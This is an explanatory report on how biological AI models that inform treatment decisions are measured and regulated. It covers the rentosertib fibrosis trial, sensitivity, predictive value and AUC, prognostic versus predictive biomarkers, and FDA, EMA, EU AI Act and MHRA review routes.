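# Trustworthiness requirements for biological AI models in treatment decisions

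## What are biological AI models, and where do they affect treatment?

Biological AI models are trained on molecular, cellular or tissue data to predict a biological property or a patient's outcome. Some use a stretch of DNA to estimate what a mutation does to a gene. Others use an image of a tumour section to estimate how the disease will progress. Researchers use many of these models only to decide which experiment to run next, and a wrong prediction wastes some weeks of laboratory work. When a doctor chooses a drug based on a prediction, an error can harm the patient, so regulators and clinicians ask for evidence before a model's output may influence treatment.

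Four properties recur in trustworthiness requirements for these models. Reliability means that the model performs as well on new patients and in new laboratories as it did during development. Calibrated uncertainty means that the confidence attached to a prediction matches how often such predictions are right. Fairness means that the model works about equally well for different groups of patients, such as people of different ancestry. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can trace how the model produces its output. Official texts don't give the four equal prominence. For example, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), a set of ten short principles from the EU's medicines regulator, the European Medicines Agency, mentions reliability and interpretability but does not use the words "fairness" or "uncertainty".

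### Four kinds of model

Many of these models are foundation models, which are large models that developers pre-train on broad data and then adapt to narrower tasks. Pre-training mostly needs no labels, because the developer hides part of each example and trains the model to fill it in. Adaptation needs labelled examples, such as tumours whose response to a drug is known. *Biological Foundation Models for Complex Disease Research and Clinical Translation* (Noll-Walker and Chen, 2026) describes three ways to adapt a model. Developers can leave the model unchanged and train a small predictor on its internal representations. They can retrain the whole model, which takes more labelled data and may overwrite what it learned before. Or they can update a small share of its parameters, a compromise that suits patient studies because their datasets are often small.

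Sequence models take in DNA letters or the amino acids of a protein. DNABERT and the Nucleotide Transformer, two early DNA models, learned by filling in hidden pieces of sequence. A newer one, AlphaGenome, predicts how a change in the DNA alters gene activity, splicing (the cutting and joining of a gene's transcript) and the binding of regulatory proteins. Noll-Walker and Chen give the example of a small insertion near the gene TAL1 that causes a form of leukaemia. AlphaGenome predicted that the insertion creates a new regulatory element and raises the activity of TAL1, some 7,500 DNA letters away. Laboratory work had already established that mechanism, so this was an easier test than predicting an unknown one. You, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as a Multifaceted Toolkit for Antibacterial Drug Discovery against Resistance* that protein models need millions of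 sequences for pre-training, then hundreds to thousands of labelled examples to learn to find antibacterial peptides.

Single-cell models take a list of how active each gene is in one cell and predict the cell's type, its disease state, or how it would change if a gene were switched off. Public collections supply the training data; *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (Karim, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) lists CELLxGENE for cells and UniProtKB for proteins. The way developers encode the gene list matters because a model cannot learn from information the encoding discards. Geneformer ranks the genes within each cell, which makes it less sensitive to how deeply the laboratory sequenced the sample but may discard real differences in amount. scGPT sorts the amounts into bins, and scFoundation keeps them as continuous numbers.

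Tissue-slide models analyse the stained sections that pathologists already use to diagnose cancer. A digital slide is too large to process at once, so developers usually cut it into tiles, have the model turn each tile into a set of numbers, and combine these into one prediction for the patient, such as a tumour subtype, a likely mutation or a survival estimate. STORM, which Noll-Walker and Chen also describe, was trained on tissue images from 18 organs with gene activity measured at matching spots, and it predicts gene activity from a routine image alone. In kidney cancer, it identified tumour regions whose marker genes were associated with shorter progression-free survival in a separate group of patients.

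Predictors of drug response estimate how well a drug will work by combining data types, such as a tumour's gene activity and the drug's chemical structure. Adding scFoundation's representations improved predictions of the concentration at which a drug achieves half its maximal inhibition. This is a laboratory measure of sensitivity and does not establish that a patient will get better. More ambitious models use images, health records and molecular data to simulate how one patient's disease would develop under alternative treatments. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,455 records on such simulators and related work. Only 14 studies met its strict definition, and most current studies were retrospective (run on patients whose outcomes were already known), limited to one task, or preclinical. Noll-Walker and Chen reach a similar conclusion about sequence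 and single-cell models, which have many good benchmark results but few tests that follow patients forward in time.

### From the laboratory to the patient

A model's output can decide something at seven points, and what happens after the decision differs a lot between them.

| Point on the path | What the output can decide | What tests the decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | Which protein a new drug should act on | Laboratory work, animal studies and every later trial of the drug |
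| First human dose | How much the first volunteers receive | Monitoring, once the volunteers have taken it |
| Trial enrolment | Which patients enter a trial | The trial's result, for the kind of patient it enrolled |
| Reading of trial endpoints | Whether a patient counts as improved | Human readers, if the trial uses them; otherwise the error enters the result |
| Choice of treatment | Which drug or dose a patient gets | The patient's own course, with no comparison |
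| Product for one patient | The make-up of a treatment built for that person | Trials of the design method, never of that single product beforehand |
| Interpretation of a genetic variant | Whether a DNA change counts as a cause of disease | Family, laboratory and clinical evidence, where it exists |

The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) also links risk to how directly a model affects patients. AI in drug discovery may have "low regulatory impact" when poor performance harms only the developer. Modelling that informs the first study in humans affects patient safety, and the agency wants developers to build and test it with that in mind. In early trials, most data analysis is low risk, but using AI to assign treatments or doses can put patients at high risk. If a model helps assess the main endpoint of a late-stage trial,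 the agency expects the developer to test it first on newly collected data and to freeze it before anyone learns who received which treatment. The agency assigns both high patient risk and high regulatory impact to models that influence which patients should get a medicine, or at what dose, and asks for a fallback treatment strategy in case the technology fails.

Regulators require more evidence for models that pose more risk, because the trust a model needs depends on what will catch its mistakes. They first define a model's context of use, which is its role and scope in answering one question. They then assess its model risk, which combines how much the output influences the decision with how much harm a wrong decision would do.

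### Rentosertib: a case where the trial does the checking

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring disease of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The approved drugs only slow it, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from November 2026. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI at two steps in its search for a better drug. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its program PandaOmics ranked possible targets using molecular data from scarred tissue, biological networks, papers, patents and a score for relevance to ageing. The protein TNIK ranked highest among the kinases, a large family of signalling enzymes. A second program, Chemistry42, generated and refined small molecules to block TNIK. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis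 in preclinical and clinical models*, report that getting from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months. They then tested the drug, now called rentosertib, in a placebo-controlled safety trial with 78 healthy participants.

After that, the drug went through ordinary testing. The company's researchers describe the phase 2a trial in *AI Meets IPF*. It was randomised and enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. It was also double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo. The primary endpoint was safety, and Insilico Medicine reported in June 2025 that the trial met it, with similar rates of adverse events in all groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among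 the rare adverse events.

The result that drew attention was a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, which is the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the confidence intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

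Whether the drug beats placebo depends on the difference between the two group averages, 118.7 mL, and not on the fact that the 60 mg group's own interval excludes zero. The two intervals extend about 87.5 and 95.9 mL either side of their averages. Combining them in a rough calculation, √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130, puts the difference between about −11 and +249 mL. Most of that range favours the drug, but it includes zero. In groups this small, a single patient can also noticeably change the average. One placebo patient's lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of the trial, and in a group of 17 an error of 600 mL shifts the average by 35 mL. The researchers ran a further analysis without that patient and one similar case in a drug group. Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator, said at the time that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to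 confirm the findings.

Such a study is now running. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced a randomised, placebo-controlled phase 3 trial, with a planned 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. It announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, so no patient will finish the treatment before September 2027. A parallel phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients, was enrolling when the Chinese results came out. Whether the drug works is still an open question, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, treats it as one.

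None of this requires trusting PandaOmics. If TNIK was a poor choice of target, the phase 3 trial should show it, rentosertib should not reach pharmacies, and the company would lose its money. Trial participants do carry some risk, which is why regulators place the first human dose much higher on their scale than the choice of target. A successful trial would be only weak evidence of how often PandaOmics is right, because it tests one target. You et al. apply the same standard to antibiotics. They hold that AI can rank hypotheses and candidates, but that the decision has to rest on experiments and then clinical evaluation. No regulator has yet approved an antibacterial drug that AI discovered or designed.

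Suppose a model recommends drug A over drug B for a woman with cancer. Both drugs passed their trials, but those trials didn't test how well the model chooses between them. If she takes A and her tumour grows, her doctor can't know whether B would have done better, because she never took B in the same circumstances. Unless someone runs a trial of the model itself, all the evidence about how well it chooses has to come from measurements of the model made before her appointment.

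### Measuring a model

Those measurements begin with a division of the data. Training data set the model's parameters. Tuning data help the developer choose between versions of the model and fix cut-offs. Test data stay apart from all development, and the developer uses them only to measure performance. (Machine-learning papers often call the tuning data the "validation set", which confuses medical readers, for whom validation is the test.)

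Suppose a model is tested on data from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom respond to a drug. It correctly labels 90 of the 100 responders as likely responders, but wrongly gives 90 of the other 900 patients the same label.

- Sensitivity is the share of true responders that the model flags: 90/100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-responders that it correctly leaves unflagged: 810/900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do respond: 90/(90 + 90) = 50%.

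A doctor treating a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which here is only 50% even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It also depends on the share of patients who are responders. If 500 of the 1,000 were responders, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. A figure from a specialist cancer centre may therefore not hold in a general hospital, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

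A small test set also makes a model's measured sensitivity less certain. A model that finds 90 of 100 responders has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94% (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). Finding 9 of 10 gives the same sensitivity, but the interval is about 60% to 98%.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient counts as a likely responder. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen responder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-responder, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two responders score 0.9 and 0.6 and three non-responders score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the responder scores higher in five of the six possible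 pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged because the order would be the same, but it would also halve any probabilities the scores were meant to represent, so a high AUC is no evidence of calibration.

### Prognostic and predictive biomarkers

A model can do well on all these measures and still be useless for choosing between treatments. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates something about health or disease, and a model's score can serve as one. A prognostic biomarker forecasts a patient's outcome under a given treatment or none. A predictive biomarker shows which patients gain more from one treatment than from another.

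Imagine that 60% of patients with a high score respond to drug A and 40% to drug B, while among patients with a low score 30% respond to A and 10% to B. The score forecasts outcomes well. But A is better by 20 percentage points in both groups, so everyone should get A and the score changes nothing. It is prognostic only. Now suppose that high-score patients respond at 60% to A and 30% to B, and low-score patients at 30% to either. The gain from A is 30 points in one group and zero in the other, and the score is predictive. Written out, with Δ for the gain:

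Δ(score) = P(response | drug A, score) − P(response | drug B, score)

The score is predictive, on this scale, if Δ differs between high and low scores. Response rates on drug A are 60% and 30% in both examples, so we could not distinguish the two examples with a study in which everyone took A. We would need a comparison group, ideally a randomised one.

The rentosertib trial shows how easily a sign of improvement can be mistaken for a predictor of response. Blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making collagen, fell during treatment, and they fell further in patients whose lung capacity improved. *AI Meets IPF* suggests that COL1A1 might therefore predict who responds best, but the fall may simply be another sign of the improvement. To show that COL1A1 is predictive, the researchers would need to measure it before treatment, then compare the drug's advantage over placebo in patients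 with high and low levels. Splitting the groups of 18 and 17 patients this way would leave about nine in each half.

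## Who decides whether a model may be used, and under which rules?

No single authority approves biological AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and medical devices, and it normally reviews a model only when someone submits the model as a device or relies on it in a drug application. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines, while independent organisations called notified bodies check medical devices and diagnostic tests. A hospital laboratory that builds a model for its own patients may not need permission from any of them.

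The texts these bodies publish also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind developers. In guidance, an agency explains how it currently intends to apply the law, but developers may meet the legal standard in another way. In a discussion paper, an agency only seeks opinions. In practice, guidance has more influence than its nonbinding status suggests, because the agency that wrote it also decides on the application.

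According to the FDA's website (2026), Executive Order 14434 now has US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Both terms still appear in FDA documents during the transition. The new term applies regardless of a model's ability, so it includes a small model that scores tumour slides.

### Evidence in a drug application

When a drug company uses a model to choose trial participants or to measure the result, regulators judge the model as part of the evidence for the drug and don't approve it separately. US law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from adequate and well-controlled studies. In the EU, the company must show that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. These requirements are legally binding, but most advice on what makes a model good enough to contribute to the evidence is non-binding guidance.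 The FDA published a draft seven-step process for assessing models in January 2025, and the EMA has the reflection paper described in the previous section.

The two agencies also agreed on the ten principles of good AI practice that the EMA published in early 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026), notes that the principles are not legally binding but expects EMA assessors to judge applications against them. The firm advises companies to treat them as a checklist. EU regulators have not yet issued more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development, but it is in their work plan for 2026 to 2028. In 2025, companies were already talking to the regulators about models that predict clinical outcomes, select patients and assess trial endpoints. The regulators acknowledge that their tools for validating and auditing models lag behind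 adoption.

A developer who expects many drug programmes to use the same model can ask for qualification, a regulator's opinion that a method may be relied on for a stated context of use. The EMA qualified AIM-NASH, a model that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials, in 2025. Qualification is voluntary and doesn't permit hospitals to use the model in routine care. The developer usually needs to go through one of the device routes for that.

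### Medical devices in the United States

Software that a developer intends for diagnosing or treating disease can be a medical device under US law, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. The developer can then bring it to market by one of three main routes, depending on its risk and whether a similar device already exists.

- **Clearance**, also called 510(k) after a section of the statute, requires the developer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. Most AI devices have taken this route, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that it often requires no clinical trial.
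- **De Novo** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and nothing comparable on sale. The developer has to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA sets controls for the new category. Later products can then seek clearance by comparison with it. In 2025 the FDA used this route for ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates long-term outcomes of prostate cancer from biopsy slides.
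- **Premarket approval** is for the highest-risk devices. The developer has to prove safety and effectiveness with the device's own evidence, which usually includes clinical studies.

These requirements are binding. The FDA can clear a model without evidence that it benefits patients, because clearance can be based on equivalence to an older device that nobody tested for benefit either. Major changes to a model normally need a new submission, unless the FDA accepted a change control plan in advance.

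A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely and effectively. The FDA generally aims to authorise the test and the drug at the same time, and under the drug's label, doctors select patients with an authorised test. Most companion diagnostics have gone through premarket approval, because a false result can lead doctors to withhold an effective drug or prescribe a useless one. Developers often test the diagnostic on samples from the drug's own trial, so a weak trial weakens the evidence for both products.

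### The proposal for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content. An assistant that writes a treatment plan from a tumour's molecular profile would count as such a device, even if a conventional biological model did part of the work, but a slide model that returns one score probably would not. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

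Such a system is difficult for the FDA to regulate because it can give endlessly varied answers. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA's paper suggests that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an alternative in which the FDA would place each function on two axes. The first is whether the function offers information, directs an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. These axes resemble model influence and decision consequence, which regulators already use for models in drug applications. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions aimed at patients may need stricter controls, because patients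 are less able to recognise an error.

The tests would be based partly on how doctors qualify, a comparison that Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. A device would start with benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test questions and data. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could involve running the system on past patients' records, having clinicians judge its answers, running it alongside real care without anyone acting on its output ("shadow deployment"), or doing a prospective study. Doctors qualify through years of supervised practice as well as exams, so a lot depends on how demanding the clinical confirmation is. The FDA has asked for advice on endpoints and sample sizes.

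Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, finds much of this familiar, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz's more serious complaint is that the paper doesn't first explain how a developer should specify what a generative device must do, since the pass mark for any test has to come from that specification. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It has offered this arrangement in earlier guidance but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that monitoring may also need to cover the underlying foundation model, which another company may control.

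None of this is even draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and not to regulate software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The FDA's authority is also in dispute. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale fit existing processes, but some of the monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter want Congress to create a separate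 licensing body, the Office of Clinical AI Oversight. They consider licensing most important for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision.

### Devices and diagnostics in the European Union

Two EU regulations cover models used in treatment decisions, one for medical devices (2017/745) and one for in vitro diagnostics (2017/746), which are tests on samples taken from the body. A model that analyses tumour sections or DNA usually falls under the diagnostics regulation, which sorts tests by risk from class A (lowest) to class D (highest). Companion diagnostics and many other cancer and genetic tests are in class C.

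The developer must show that what the test measures is related to the disease or treatment response (scientific validity), that the test measures it correctly and repeatably (analytical performance), and that the results match what happens in patients (clinical performance). For all but the lowest-risk tests, a notified body reviews this evidence and the developer's quality system before the product can go on sale. Citeline's *EMA Explains Process For Assessing Suitability Of Biomarkers With Concerned Medicines* confirms that companion diagnostics cannot skip this review.

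Before certifying a companion diagnostic, the notified body must also ask a medicines regulator whether the test suits the drug. EMA guidance sets out the procedure for cases that come to the agency. The notified body must consider the regulator's opinion but makes the final decision on the certificate. *EMA publishes Guidance on Companion Diagnostics* quotes part of the legal definition, which covers devices "essential for the safe and effective use" of a medicine. A model that only gives a doctor additional information about prognosis would not normally meet this definition.

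In the EU, one body certifies the test and another assesses the drug. In November 2026 the EMA opened a consultation on a draft guideline about what it needs for drug assessments, which RAPS's *Euro Roundup* also reported. *Predictive biomarker assays in the context of medicinal product lifecycle* covers applications for medicines whose use depends on a biomarker. It calls for robust data on both the biomarker and the assay that measures it, gathered throughout clinical development. It also advises on how to describe the biomarker and its test in the official product information for doctors. If a model's score determines who gets the medicine, the model is presumably part of the assay, and its developer would have to plan for these evidence requirements long before the final trial.

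EMA's *Concept paper on predictive biomarker-based assay development* (2017) announced the plan for this guideline nine years before the draft. The aim then was to replace an older paper on developing genetic biomarkers alongside drugs. The draft is not binding, and the final version will still be guidance, but a company that ignores it would still have to persuade EMA that its medicine reaches the right patients.

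### Tests developed inside one laboratory

Many molecular tests are never sold as products. A laboratory designs the test, runs it on samples that doctors send in, and returns a report. For decades the FDA held that it could regulate these laboratory-developed tests as devices, but mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out that policy over four years, which would have put most new tests, including those with an AI component, under device requirements.

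Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. It held that a test performed by a laboratory is a professional service and that Congress had not given the FDA power to regulate it as a device. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

The remaining rules come mainly from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 law on laboratory quality. It applies to laboratories, which inspectors check regularly. A laboratory that introduces its own test must establish the test's accuracy, its precision and the range of results it can report. CLIA does not require evidence that the result predicts anything useful about the patient, so a laboratory could comply using a model that gives the same sample the same score every time, even if the score has no bearing on which drug works.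 Some states go further. New York, for example, reviews many such tests before laboratories may offer them to its residents. Insurers can also demand evidence before they pay.

The EU has its own exemption for tests that a health institution makes and uses itself, so no notified body reviews them. The institution still has to meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements, run a quality system and document the test, and it may not supply the test to another organisation. It must also justify using its own test when an equivalent product is on the market, although legislators have postponed that condition.

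### Decision-support software that is exempt from review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition of a medical device altogether. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
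2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Tissue-slide models don't qualify, because a slide scan is a medical image. A model that works from a finished laboratory report listing a tumour's mutations is more likely to qualify than one that processes the sequencing machine's raw signal, but it must also give the doctor more to review than a recommendation. A foundation model that turns the activity of thousands of genes into one recommendation, and shows the doctor nothing else, would probably fail the fourth condition.

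The FDA decides how strictly to apply these words, and in 2022 it issued guidance that made the exemption harder to obtain. According to HealthExec's *Gottlieb*, the agency worried that doctors who were short of time or unsure of themselves would defer to the software. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in early 2025 that the agency had gone too far. In AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he warns that the FDA could classify software as a device merely because it combines scans, consultation notes and laboratory results in a way that a clinician can't fully follow. An entire electronic records system might then need FDA review because of one AI feature.

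That dispute is hard to settle by reading the statute, because it depends on whether doctors check the recommendations. If they do, FDA review adds delay for little gain, but if they mostly accept them without checking, the safeguard that justifies the exemption is missing.

When the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, it relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It had previously treated such software as outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This enforcement policy does not change the statute, so a later FDA could reverse it. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) calls the January changes useful but modest. Its authors have ties to Harrison.ai, whose petition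 for an alternative route for some radiology devices the FDA rejected.

### Models built in academic hospitals

The laboratory ruling and the decision-support exemption leave a gap. Suppose a university hospital trains a model on its own scans and records, then uses it on its own wards. The hospital sells nothing and may not be running a laboratory test, but the software doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images.

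Gottlieb has proposed that Congress write a separate framework for such models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb thinks they should neither be subject to the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated, and that three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan. University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, makes a related request in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). It asks the US health department for sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can try out a product under adapted rules. UC Health develops such models, so it would be among the organisations to benefit.

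The case for a middle route is fairly strong because federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also notes that every state introduced AI-related legislation in 2025. But hospitals would need the capacity to supervise their own use of AI, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, finds that capacity concentrated in a small number of well-resourced institutions. Academic centres are likely to be among them, which supports Gottlieb's decision to limit the proposal to those centres rather than extend it to every hospital.

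### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act is binding EU law that applies on top of the device and diagnostics regulations. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs assessment by an outside body such as a notified body. Most slide and sequence models sold for treatment decisions would count as high-risk. An in-house hospital test appears not to, because no notified body assesses it. The Act does not apply to models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

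The developer of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- tell users how accurate the system is and where its limits lie;
- design it so that people can oversee it and override its output;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

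Hospitals must also follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or AUC, so what counts as "appropriate" accuracy will depend on technical standards and on the notified body's judgement. One notified body can in principle check the Act's requirements together with those of the device regulations.

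These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

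Medical devices appear to have kept their place in the Act, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a different section of the Act's product list, as part of a separate revision of the device regulations. Most of the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could write AI requirements into the device rules instead. Supporters of the change see two overlapping sets of paperwork for the same product, but the overlap is only partial because the device regulations contain no equally explicit duty to examine training data for bias.

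### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under general device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which bind manufacturers. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess higher-risk products. Manufacturers of many diagnostic tests and some software can still self-certify, though the MHRA intends to tighten this. Great Britain still accepts many devices certified under EU rules, and Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations.

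Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which developers and regulators work through problems that existing rules handle badly. In 2025 it also set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Much of the MHRA's advice on good practice comes from work with other regulators. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* reports that the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada issued recommended principles for machine-learning devices in 2021, and that an international forum of regulators turned them into a common document in 2025. British and American officials have since discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

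### The routes compared

| Route | Who reviews the model | What the developer must show | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug application, US or EU | FDA, or EMA and national agencies | That the evidence for the drug is sound, including the model's part in it | Drug law binds; most AI-specific texts are guidance |
| US medical device | FDA | Equivalence to an existing device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Yes |
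| US companion diagnostic | FDA, usually alongside the drug | That the test finds the patients who should or should not get the drug | Yes |
| EU diagnostic | Notified body, except in the lowest class; a medicines regulator also advises on companion diagnostics | Scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance | Yes |
| Test from one US laboratory | The laboratory itself, with CLIA inspections; some states | Accurate and repeatable measurement | Yes, but with no federal demand for proof of clinical value |
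| Test from one EU health institution | The institution, under national supervision | Basic safety and performance, and reasons for not buying an equivalent | Yes, with some conditions postponed |
| Exempt US decision support | Nobody at the FDA | That the software meets the four statutory conditions, if challenged | The statute binds; its interpretation is guidance |
| High-risk system under the EU AI Act | Usually the notified body that reviews the device | Risk control, suitable data, human oversight and accuracy | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
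| Device in Great Britain | Approved body, or the manufacturer in low-risk classes | Safety and performance | Yes |
| Generative AI device, as the FDA might review it | FDA | Benchmark results and clinical confirmation | No, a discussion paper |

### One slide model on three routes

A hypothetical model examines a routine tumour section and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its developers believe that patients who score 70 or more benefit from drug A, while the rest do better on standard treatment. The model is frozen, so its parameters are the same wherever it runs.

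In a drug trial, the company uses the score to decide who may enrol. The FDA and the EMA examine the model as part of the evidence for drug A, and the FDA may also have to authorise the trial's use of the test if a wrong score could seriously harm participants. Suppose the company enrols only patients who score at least 70, and the drug beats standard treatment. The trial would show that the drug works in those patients, but not that the score is a predictive biomarker, because patients who scored below 70 did not take the drug in the trial and might have benefited just as much.

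To sell the model as a companion diagnostic, the developer has to satisfy the FDA in the United States and, in the EU, a notified body, which consults a medicines regulator. Both would want the developer to measure how often a change of scanner moves a score across the cut-off. If the same slide scores 72 on one hospital's scanner and 68 on another's, with the cut-off in between, the patient's treatment depends on the scanner. The developer also has to link the score to the drug's effect, normally with samples from the trial. From August 2028, unless EU legislators change the law again, it will have to meet the AI Act's requirements too.

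If a US hospital laboratory builds the same model and runs it only on samples it receives, CLIA requires the laboratory to establish that the score is accurate and repeatable, so it should find the scanner problem too. But outside states such as New York, the laboratory may not need to show any regulator that patients above 70 gain more from drug A before a doctor prescribes based on the score. If the laboratory then sells the software to a second hospital, the FDA's device rules apply because the software is being sold as a product.

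## How do regulators decide how much evidence a model needs?

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on model risk, so the same model may need little documentation in one role and a demanding test in another. The most detailed public method for deciding the amount is for drug applications, in the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes office work, such as drafting a submission, and drug discovery, so Insilico Medicine's choice of TNIK would not have needed this assessment.

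### The seven steps

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model predicts, how the company will use the output, and what other evidence bears on the same question.
3. Assess the model risk by combining model influence (the weight of the output relative to the other evidence) with decision consequence (the significance of the harm from a wrong decision).
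4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility, which means trust in its performance for that one context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Step 4 involves most of the work. The company describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture and explains why it chose that approach. It also describes the training and tuning data and how it established the labels. It then reports the model's performance, with confidence intervals, on test data that were not used in development and might come from a different trial or health system. If a person will make the decision with the model's help, the FDA wants the test to evaluate the person and the model together. The agency may request minimal information of this kind for some low-risk models, but all of it and more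 for a high-risk model.

The FDA asks companies that use a pre-trained model to name the dataset used for pre-training and explain how they obtained or developed the model. This could be difficult for a company that builds on a foundation model, because it may have little to report if the original developer never published its data. The FDA asks for these details only "as applicable" and in proportion to risk, which leaves room for negotiation but doesn't settle what happens when a high-risk model is built on one with undocumented pre-training data.

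After a poor result at step 7, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of that is enough, the company has to revise or abandon the context of use.

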